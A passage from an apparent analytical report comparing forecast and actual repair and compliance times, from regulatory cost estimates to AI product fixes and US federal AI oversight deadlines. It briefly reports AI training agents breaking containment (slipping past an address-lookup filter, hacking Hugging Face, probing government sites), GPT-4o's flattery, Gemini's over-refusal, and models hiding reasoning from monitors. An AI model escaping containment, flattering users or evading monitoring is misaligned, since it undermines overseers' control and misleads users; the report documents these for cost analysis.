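They also ask why new technology doesn't bring the cost of public construction below estimates in the same way. One likely reason is that a factory can often choose how to meet a pollution limit, while a contractor hired to build a dam can't substitute something else. Another is that construction agencies and their contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to draw attention to rising costs.

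Regulators also have reasons to choose a high cost estimate. Many laws require them to show that an existing technology can meet the rule, so they use the price of that technology. Companies will buy it only if they can't find anything cheaper, which makes the estimate closer to a maximum than an average. A high estimate is easier to defend in court against a company that says it can't afford to comply.

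Much of the data on what a proposed rule would cost comes from the companies that would have to pay. They may exaggerate to weaken the rule, but they can also overestimate honestly. An engineer estimating the cost may quote the price of an existing product, because designing something cheaper would waste time if the rule never took effect.

Industry's forecasts are usually worse than regulators'. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that focused on industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, 11 of them by more than a factor of two. An earlier study for the EPA compared industry and agency forecasts of capital spending for the same five rules. Industry's forecasts were too high for four rules and the EPA's for three, a fairly small difference.

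Companies also correct regulators' mistakes selectively. If a forecast is much too low, the affected industry will probably complain, but nobody has an equally strong reason to challenge one that is much too high. OSHA's forecast for its formaldehyde rule was too high because it missed an important substitute. Harrington and colleagues think somebody would probably have caught a mistake that made the rule look too cheap. Agencies also tend to soften rules, sometimes days before issuing them, in response to comments, and may not update the forecast to match.

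### Rules that cost far more than forecast

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires American fuel companies to use biofuels, was much more expensive than the EPA expected. Companies can comply by buying credits, and in 2013 and 2014 credit prices were as much as 1,400 percent above the EPA's cost estimates, according to Morgenstern. Those peaks overstate the real cost because they probably included some speculation, but average prices were also well above the forecast.

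The EPA expected producers to make large amounts of ethanol cheaply from grasses and farm waste, but Fraas and colleagues explain that the technology did not become available on that scale. Regulators often overestimate costs by ignoring future inventions. Here the EPA's estimate was too low because it assumed a new technology would be widely available.

Another example is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals. It requires companies listed in the United States to assess the internal controls behind their financial reports, such as checks on who can approve a payment. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the assessments would cost an average of about $91,000 per company each year. The estimate left out the cost of having an outside auditor check the controls.

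In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million. That is 48 times the regulator's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of about $5 billion, and their costs included auditors' fees. A fairer baseline is the association's survey from the year before, in which companies expected to spend about $3.1 million. Actual spending was 1.4 times that. The companies' forecast was too low even though many of them disliked the rule and had a motive to exaggerate its cost. One likely reason is that a company's accounts draw on systems in every department, so checking controls in one place tends to lead to more work elsewhere.

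### Software that predicts repair times

SonarQube allows a more direct test of repair estimates. The program scans code for violations of its coding rules, predicts how long each will take to fix, and reports the total as "technical debt". Researchers have compared its predictions with the times that junior developers recorded.

Saarimäki, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time*, asked 65 novices to fix violations in 15 open-source Java projects. SonarQube generally overestimated the time needed and was least accurate for bugs. Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time*, added 16 developers and six projects and also found that SonarQube overestimated in most cases. Their 81 participants include the original 65, so the two studies are only partly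 independent. The participants were final-year undergraduates at the University of Bari in Italy.

*How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?* (Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues, 2020) used a new group of 185 students, 133 at Tampere University in Finland and 52 at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. Teams spent two or three months developing their own software, then received a list of the problems SonarQube had found in it. They fixed as many as they could and recorded how long each took. Their instructors scanned the code again to check the fixes.

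Lenarduzzi and colleagues' results support the claim that most of the students' fixes took less time than SonarQube predicted. They also conclude that the students never spent more than half the predicted time, but their detailed results contradict this. At Tampere, 19 of the 104 types of problem that students fixed took longer than predicted. At Novi Sad, the predictions for "code smells" (code that works but is hard to maintain) seem to have averaged only about 1.6 times the actual time, and the conclusion would require at least 2.

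Most of these fixes were tiny. The Tampere teams made about 2,570 in 164 hours, roughly four minutes each, and the Novi Sad teams made 497 in 20 hours, about two and a half minutes each. SonarQube had already found the problems, and a fix was finished when SonarQube no longer reported a violation. Repairs in practice seldom have such a clear end point and often include time spent looking for the cause or waiting for approval.

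The samples may also leave out some of the harder work. Only 11 of the 26 Tampere teams provided usable data, and those teams left 37 percent of their problems unfixed. The Bari teams chose which problems to fix. The Tampere and Novi Sad students worked on code they had recently written, so they probably understood it better than a new developer would. Lenarduzzi and colleagues suggest that some students may have made quick, untidy fixes, although the later scans found no new problems.

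The closest equivalent in AI is probably something like correcting a single faulty rule in a filter. The SonarQube results suggest that a standard allowance for such a job could be too high, but they don't help much in forecasting how long it takes to retrain a model.

### Sorting estimates by who makes them and what they cover

One possible rule is that estimates run high when an outsider or opponent makes them, when the task is small, or when the method can change. They run low when the owner of a large, linked system makes them. The cases so far support some parts of this rule better than others:

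| Estimate | Who made it | Kind of work | Actual divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repair, OMB | Owner | Large, linked | 3.7 |
| Year 2000 repair, INPUT | Outsider | Large, linked | 0.77 |
| Year 2000 repair, Gartner | Outsider | Large, linked | 0.28 |
| 12 safety and environmental rules | Mostly opponents | Method often flexible | Below 0.5 for 11 rules |
| SonarQube fixes | Outside tool | Tiny, separate | Usually below 1.0 |
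| Median IT project | Owner | Mostly small or medium | 1.0 |
| Student theses (time) | Owner | Small | 1.6 |
| Renewable fuel | Regulator | New technology needed | Up to about 15 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, first year | Companies affected | Large, linked | 1.4 |

The evidence on who makes the estimate is the most useful, because some of it covers different forecasters estimating the same work. The Year 2000 forecasts fit this part of the rule, and so do Buehler and colleagues' experiments, where people were optimistic about their own tasks but not about other people's. But being an outsider doesn't guarantee a high estimate. The EPA, an outsider, underestimated the cost of renewable fuel. Even the companies affected by Sarbanes-Oxley, which had a motive to exaggerate its cost, underestimated it.

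There is also fairly good evidence that estimates run high when companies can change how they comply. The evidence comes from rules with tradable permits and from cases such as car painting, where companies found a cheaper method. This freedom matters only if a cheaper method exists, and the fuel companies didn't have one.

Task size is the explanation with the weakest support. SonarQube overestimated how long tiny fixes would take, but students underestimated how long their theses would take, and small IT projects had about the same risk of extreme overruns as large ones. The SonarQube fixes may have been quick because they were independent, so a mistake in one rarely created work elsewhere. That would fit the cascade explanation of IT overruns, in which the connections between parts of a project matter more than its size.

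The last part of the rule, that owners of large, linked systems estimate too low, fits the Year 2000 repair and most of the construction record. Exceptions include the federal water projects in a 1972 study, mentioned by Harrington and colleagues, that found a tendency to overestimate costs. In IT, the median project kept to its budget, so this part of the rule mainly describes the risk of a very large overrun.

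The rule comes from the same cases that support it, so it still needs testing on new ones. For now, it is mainly useful for deciding whether to add an uplift. Adding one was reasonable for the leaking customer-service assistant because the company's own engineers made the estimate. If the company had given the same figure while fighting a regulator's order to make the repair, an uplift could have inflated an estimate that was already too high. Industry estimates of the cost of AI regulation need the same caution.

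## Promised and actual repair times for deployed AI products

When a well-known AI product fails, the company that makes it often says when it expects to have a fix. Comparing those estimates with what happened gives a small public record of repair forecasts for AI itself.

| Product and fault | Public statement | What followed | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, inaccurate images of people | 26 February 2024: back in the "next couple of weeks" | Back on 28 August 2024, for paying users only | 9 to 13 |
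| Microsoft Recall, insecure storage of screenshots | 13 June 2024: test version in the coming weeks | Test version on 22 November 2024 | 4 to 8 |
| Microsoft Recall, second promise | 21 August 2024: test version in October | Same | 1.3 |
| Microsoft Recall, third promise | 31 October 2024: test version by December | Same | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, flattery | 27 April 2025: fixes that day and that week | Earlier version back by 2 May 2025 | Below 1.0 |
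| ChatGPT, missing parental controls | 2 September 2025: within a month | Released on 29 September 2025 | 0.9 |
| Waymo, passing stopped school buses | 5 November 2025: updates already in place | Violations continued into 2026 | None |
| OpenAI, containment of models in training | September 2026: conditions but no date | Training resumed on 1 October 2026 | None |

Each ratio uses times measured from the day of the statement. Some promises were vague, so the Gemini range is based on reading "a couple of weeks" as two to three weeks, and the first Recall range is based on reading "the coming weeks" as three to six.

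The companies met three of the six repair times they stated and missed the other three. These counts don't give a usable success rate, partly because three of the six statements concern one product. The sample also over-represents famous failures, since a filter repaired quietly and on schedule doesn't make the news.

Public promises can differ from internal estimates. An executive speaking at a conference may give a hoped-for date that is earlier than the one the engineers planned for, which would make the company's forecasting look worse than it was. A company may also say nothing until the work is nearly done and then name a date it knows it can meet, which would make its forecasting look better. The table leaves out deadlines set by governments because they are not forecasts by the people doing the work.

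### Dates that slipped and dates that held

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users noticed that it drew people of many ethnicities and both sexes even where this was historically wrong, as with America's founding fathers. Google then switched off images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He promised extensive testing but gave no date for a fix.

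Three days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a timeline. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024) reported it as the "next couple of weeks", and Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) as the "next few weeks". The feature came back 184 days later. Even if "few" meant four weeks, the ratio of actual to promised time would be 6.6.

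Google restored AI image generation of people only for paying subscribers, and only in English, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after 'inaccuracy' incident* (2024). For everyone else, the repair took longer than 184 days.

The two faults may explain why the forecast was so far out. One made the model overdo something and the other made it refuse too much, so correcting either could easily have made the other worse, and Google would have had to recheck a wide range of requests after each change. The restored feature also ran on a new image model, Imagen 3. If Hassabis expected in February to adjust the old model, he was forecasting a much smaller job than the one Google finished.

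Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so people can search for anything they have seen on their computer. Microsoft planned to ship it on new computers on 18 June 2024. Security researchers who tried early copies found that Recall kept its records in a database that malicious software on the same machine could read. Microsoft pulled the feature days before the launch, so the repair came before release, but the company made its promises in public and the work was similar to repairing a deployed product.

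On 13 June 2024 Microsoft said on its Windows blog that volunteer testers would get Recall first, in the coming weeks. In August it moved the date to October, and on 31 October it moved it to December. Testers got Recall on 22 November, 162 days after the first promise. The general release began on 25 April 2025, 311 days after the original launch date. By then Microsoft had made the feature optional, encrypted the screenshots and required people to prove their identity before opening them.

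Microsoft delivered earlier than its last promise, made at the end of October. That isn't surprising, because by then it had done most of the work and little remained uncertain. But someone who bought a computer in June would have relied on the first promise.

OpenAI's parental controls are the best example of a repair delivered on time. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September OpenAI said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, change how ChatGPT responded, and get an alert if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. It released the controls 27 days later.

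Most of this was ordinary software work, such as linking accounts and switching features off, which doesn't require retraining a model. Detecting distress is harder. OpenAI had also said a week earlier that parental controls were coming, so it had probably done part of the work before it named a date. The repair time doesn't measure how well the controls protect teenagers, who have to accept the link and can open another account.

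### Rollbacks, restrictions and repairs

OpenAI's promise to fix GPT-4o's flattery was easy to keep because the company still had an earlier model to restore. On Sunday 27 April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that some fixes would arrive that day and some that week. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and the rollback took about 24 hours once it began. The company already knew how the older model behaved, so it had very little to discover.

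Training a model to flatter less took longer, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have set a date for it. On 7 August, 101 days after the rollback began, the company released GPT-5 and reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out flattery had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent.

Gemini's image feature was three weeks old when it failed, so Google had no good earlier version to restore and could only switch the feature off.

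Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has repeatedly restricted what its cars may do while it worked on a repair. In 2026 it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). By 20 April, all the affected cars had tighter limits on driving in bad weather and updated maps. Waymo filed the recall on 6 May and was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

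The same thing happened on freeways. In June, Waymo recalled cars that had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It restricted freeway driving, and NHTSA again listed the remedy as under development. In late November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

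Waymo had already patched the hand-signal fault. But it had no final fix for the freeway fault, which had led to 11 entries into closed lanes, so its cars stayed off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The descriptions of the June and November recalls suggest but don't prove that both concern the same underlying fault. If they do, Waymo had been working on it for at least five months.

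Waymo owns every car and can restrict them all remotely, so it could be much surer of when the danger would stop than of when full service would return.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also stopped work while it made a repair, although the models involved were still in training, not deployed as products. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web.

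IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it then stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI does not seem to have given an end date for the pause beforehand. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a similar condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later put the end of the pause at 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Without a promised date, the ratio of actual to promised time cannot be calculated.

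Setting a condition instead of a date makes some sense for a fault that nobody fully understands yet, because it removes the temptation to declare the work finished when the date arrives. But other people can't plan around a condition, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met this one.

OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks earlier that summer, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause afterwards, so it doesn't count as a promise kept. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its defences. It also introduced new monitoring, under which staff must pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert.

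The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one of the few cost figures for any of these cases. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will pay this for as long as it keeps the monitoring. An estimate that covered only two weeks of lost training would have missed this cost.

Even after those two weeks, a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The agent reached the internet about a month after OpenAI announced the new measures. This may have been a different weakness from the ones the company had repaired, but it was still the kind of containment failure the summer's work was meant to prevent.

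### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses is the best-documented AI repair in the table. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading.

Waymo explained the fault in its filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. This is an example of the correction cascades that Tukur and colleagues describe, since an update to one part of the system made an older part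 malfunction.

The first known case was on 22 September. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo said the Atlanta car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible. It also said it had already made improvements and would add more in its next release, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Investigates Waymo Robotaxis Over Safety Around School Buses*.

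On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The rollout finished 18 days after the decision and 56 days after the first known case, which is fast for a fleet of that size. When Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect in vehicles, it had no further work to schedule.

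#### Violations after the update

Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on 5 November that the updates were in place. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district replied on 20 November that Waymo's cars had committed five more violations since then and were averaging 1.5 a week. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo sent its letter on the day the rollout began. But another car passed a bus on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that the district took this as a sign that the changes had not solved the problem.

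The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours each school day until it had a better fix. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed the November changes were sufficient and that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24. (News reports from November 2026 give 19, a figure that probably comes from the district's earlier letters to the regulator.)

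One January incident shows how a car could pass a bus even if the November correction worked. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

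The car stopped correctly and waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. So Waymo may have fixed the fault its engineers found, but the district wanted the cars to stop passing buses, whatever the cause. The leaking customer-service assistant in the first section raised the same dispute, because the engineers had promised a filter and the customers wanted the leaks to end.

Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's cars could therefore be better than human drivers, as the company claims, and still break the law too often for a school district to accept.

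#### The regulator's query

NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, on 6 November 2026. It concerns Waymo's fleet of 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

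According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Waymo also said it would answer the regulator's questions and supported further discussion of recall procedures for self-driving software that changes over time.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a recall query isn't a finding that the repair failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, which makes it hard to interpret the claim that most came after the repair. The first known case came only eight weeks before the rollout ended, and the query came almost a year after the rollout. If there had been 12 incidents in those eight weeks and 13 in the 50 weeks that followed, most would have come after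 the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 80 percent.

Even then, the repair would have been incomplete. If the violations really stopped in March, stopping them took 160 to 190 days from the first known case, about three times the 56 days that Waymo's November date implies. Waymo has a point that a recall form with a single completion date doesn't suit software that its maker keeps changing. But on the first day of the rollout, Waymo chose to tell the district that the updates were in place, before it could have known whether they worked on the road.

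### How long to wait before calling a repair finished

Waymo met its schedule for installing the software. Testers of Microsoft's Recall also received a repaired version that still had a gap. Microsoft had added a filter to keep sensitive details out of the screenshots, but in December 2024 the computing website Tom's Hardware found that Recall saved a credit card number typed into a plain text window. Each team could tell on the day whether it had delivered the repair, but finding out whether the repair worked took longer.

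A forecaster can estimate how long to watch for a fault after a fix from how often it used to appear. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of r per week, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is e^(−rt). At Austin's old rate of 1.5 incidents a week, the chance of two weeks without one would be about 5 percent if Waymo's update had no effect. Two school weeks without an incident would therefore have been reasonable evidence that the update had helped.

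Showing that the update had removed nine tenths of the problem would take much longer. The remaining rate would be 0.15 incidents a week, and ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence takes 20 weeks without an incident, which is more than half a school year. Waymo took only 18 days to install the correction after deciding to send it.

Waymo's record since March, if accurate, covers roughly 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer break. That would be barely enough to support a 90 percent reduction in Austin, and only if citations are as complete a count as the district's own list of violations. They may not be, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

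Waiting to see whether a fault recurs takes longer when the fault is rare. If a fault used to appear once a year, a company would need three years without it to be as confident that the rate had fallen at all. In practice, the company would have to build a test that provokes the fault, and the estimate should include the time and cost of that test. A period without incidents is even weaker evidence of a fix for faults such as prompt injection, because attackers who fail one week can return with a new method the next.

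## Fitting oversight to AI already in use and auditing legacy models

The repairs in the last section began with a known fault. Owners also have to work on AI systems that nobody has seen fail, either because a new rule requires safeguards the systems lack or because the owners want to know whether an old model is safe. The forecaster has to estimate the cost of searching for problems as well as fixing them, and part of that cost recurs every year.

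The US federal government and the European Union are running large programmes of this kind, and both have changed their deadlines. Neither appears to have published its actual costs. Most of the available cost figures are estimates by people who would regulate the work, pay for it or sell it.

### Finding the systems and getting access

The owner first needs a list of the AI in use, and official lists have been as incomplete as those in the older repair programmes. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses of AI at US agencies, including 227 that agencies had marked as affecting people's rights or safety. Five weeks later, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses, 351 of them marked this way. Agencies could hardly have started 124 such uses in five weeks, so most of the increase was probably late reporting. A budget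 based on the December count would have covered only 65 percent of the 351 marked uses.

Some of the growth since then is real and some comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. At the 11 agencies in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year. The list of unaudited systems could therefore grow during a year-long audit.

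Public lists can also leave out systems that an agency knows about. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites lawsuit records showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public inventory. An auditor working from that inventory would have missed nearly half the tools. The gap doesn't prove that ICE broke a rule, because agencies may withhold some sensitive uses.

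Once auditors have a list, they need access to the systems and their records, which is harder to get when somebody else built the system. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the deployed federal systems whose developers were known. If the contract doesn't give the agency the right to see test results or training records, the agency has to negotiate for them, and the supplier has little reason to hurry.

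Access can range from reading a company's published reports to working inside its offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

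Deeper access can change an auditor's conclusions. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR used examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Auditing only the published report would have cost less, but METR would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Neither company appears to have said what this access costs. If METR's six people work on it full time, the work takes six staff-years per year, plus the time Anthropic's employees spend answering their questions.

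### Testing

The cost of testing depends heavily on the model's capability, because a useful test must include some tasks that the model fails. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) modelled what happens when the testing budget doesn't keep up with models' capabilities.

Bova used METR's data, which measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR had found that the length of task AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months. Bova found that doubling the length of a task also roughly doubled the cost of running a model on it. In his model, a full evaluation runs from tasks that the system completes 90 percent of the time to tasks that it completes 10 percent of the time. Its total cost is

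C = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d))

Here u and b are the difficulty of the hardest and easiest tasks, measured in doublings of length, and r is the number of tasks per doubling. The number of doublings of length needed to double the cost is d, which Bova put at about 1. Most of the money is therefore spent on the hardest tasks. Since the whole range moves up by one doubling every seven months, a full evaluation of the newest systems costs about 3.3 times as much as it did a year earlier.

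Bova assumes that testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first. If the easiest tasks cost almost nothing, testers with half the budget they need can only include tasks up to about half the necessary length. Their test would have been adequate seven months earlier. With a tenth of the budget, the test is about 23 months out of date.

He then simulated evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030 and checked when testers would notice that AI could do tasks that take a person about 12 days. He compared two ways of scoring. The first gives more points for harder tasks and sets a threshold for the total, which he considers close to current practice. Unless the budget was nearly full, testers using this method noticed late and sometimes never, because a system could pass every task left in the test and still score below the threshold. The second method fits a curve to how success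 falls as tasks get longer, and testers using it had no such delay even after large budget cuts.

Bova recommends the second method, but his test favours it because the simulated systems follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real systems might not follow that kind of curve. His paper doesn't give the lag in months, and his costs include running the models but not paying people to write the tasks.

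A legacy model's abilities change less once its developer stops updating it, so the price of testing it should be fairly stable. But a company can underfund the audit of its next model if it bases the budget on what it paid to audit the last one. On Bova's figures, a budget set a year earlier would cover about 30 percent of a full evaluation.

### Records, human review and monitoring

Most of the cost of documentation is staff time. Vendor estimates in Standard Intelligence's *Staffing costs* put repeating a formal EU assessment each year at 0.08 to 0.10 of a full-time job per system. Keeping up with rule changes and handling meetings and reports each take another 0.03 to 0.05. The total is between seven and ten weeks of one person's time each year. The figures come from a model of the work, and nobody seems to have checked them against timesheets.

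Standard Intelligence's *Compliance costs* explains that fitting oversight to the first system costs the most because the company has to create templates and procedures that it can reuse for later ones. A company with several systems may therefore work through them in stages, starting with the riskiest. This saves money but leaves the last systems in use without safeguards for longer.

For human review, the main costs are easy to calculate:

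reviewers needed = decisions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, each review takes three minutes, and a reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews. Checking every decision takes about 83 reviewers, while checking one in twenty takes about four. An estimate that includes "human review" without specifying the share of decisions reviewed could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

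Published estimates of oversight costs seem to be based on very little oversight. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* gives €7,764 a year per AI model, a figure originally from a 2021 study for the European Commission. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, that pays for about five hours of review a week. This might be enough for a system that makes a few important decisions, but not for one that screens thousands of people.

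Some organisations have decided that they don't have enough staff for human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would instead give AI agents very limited permissions and monitor the network continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event wanted to keep people involved.

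People are also an imperfect safeguard. Mackler argues that a rushed or deferential reviewer will miss errors, and the Waymo assistant who wrongly answered "No" about a school bus made this sort of mistake. An owner who adds reviewers should therefore pay to test them, for example by slipping known errors into their queue.

Automated monitoring needs fewer people but more computing, about 20 percent more for OpenAI's agents. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee it, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

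### Why an audit expires

An audit describes one version of a model in one use. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often in its first year that an audit of any one version would have been out of date within a few months. Not every update affects safety, but the owner has to do some testing to find out.

A model's use can also change while the model stays the same. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published a directive telling its units to share AI models with one another. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that a privacy review for one mission might not fit another. Under European law, a company that substantially modifies a system it bought, or puts it to a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers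 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

Some organisations check their AI systems at fixed intervals. The US government's personnel office, OPM (2024), planned to check an AI product when it entered service and then every year until it was withdrawn. But a change made a week after a yearly check could go unreviewed until the next one, so products also need to be checked when they are updated.

Repeated testing can multiply the cost of an audit. Suppose a full audit costs €40,000 and the owner repeats it every year. The developer also updates the model four times a year, and each update means repeating a quarter of the tests for €10,000. The total is €80,000 a year, or €320,000 over four years. Someone who budgeted for one audit would have an overrun ratio of 8.0, even though every test cost what they expected. Automating the tests would reduce this, because the owner could rerun them after an update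 for little more than the price of the computing.

### The American federal deadlines

In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* explains that the memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included testing, an impact assessment and an independent evaluation.

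MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 marked systems (91 percent) had extensions of up to a year when the deadline came. Much of the work may have been done by then, however. An official summary, *AI in Action*, reports that agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these systems and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. An agency needed an extension even if only one safeguard was missing, and independent evaluation was among the safeguards agencies most often asked for more time to complete.

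The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept most of the safeguards and gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply them. It also narrowed the category from AI that controlled or significantly influenced a decision to "high-impact" AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Of the systems Brookings could match between the two inventories, 175 kept their higher-risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained it.

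| Count | All AI uses | Higher-risk uses | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 227 | 206 had extensions |
| 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 | No updated count |
| 2025 inventory | 3,611 | 445 | Over 85% of deployed ones lacked some required information |

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard records for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA reported that its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, though its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not done. Five departments had posted no update, including Justice and Homeland Security, which together had 169 of the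 445 high-impact systems.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months after the April deadline. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days when the deadline arrived, but agencies had known the date for a year. The department's units were also using some systems before the safeguards were ready. FedScoop reported in January that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, without a finished impact assessment or plan for monitoring harm.

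The first memo gave agencies about eight months, and Homeland Security took about 28, so the ratio of actual to allowed time was roughly 3.4. The second memo gave it 12 months, and it took a little over 15 counting from that memo, a ratio of 1.3. The second ratio is fairer to the people who did the work under the revised rules, but the first is more useful to someone who wanted to know in 2024 when the safeguards would arrive.

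#### Shortening the list

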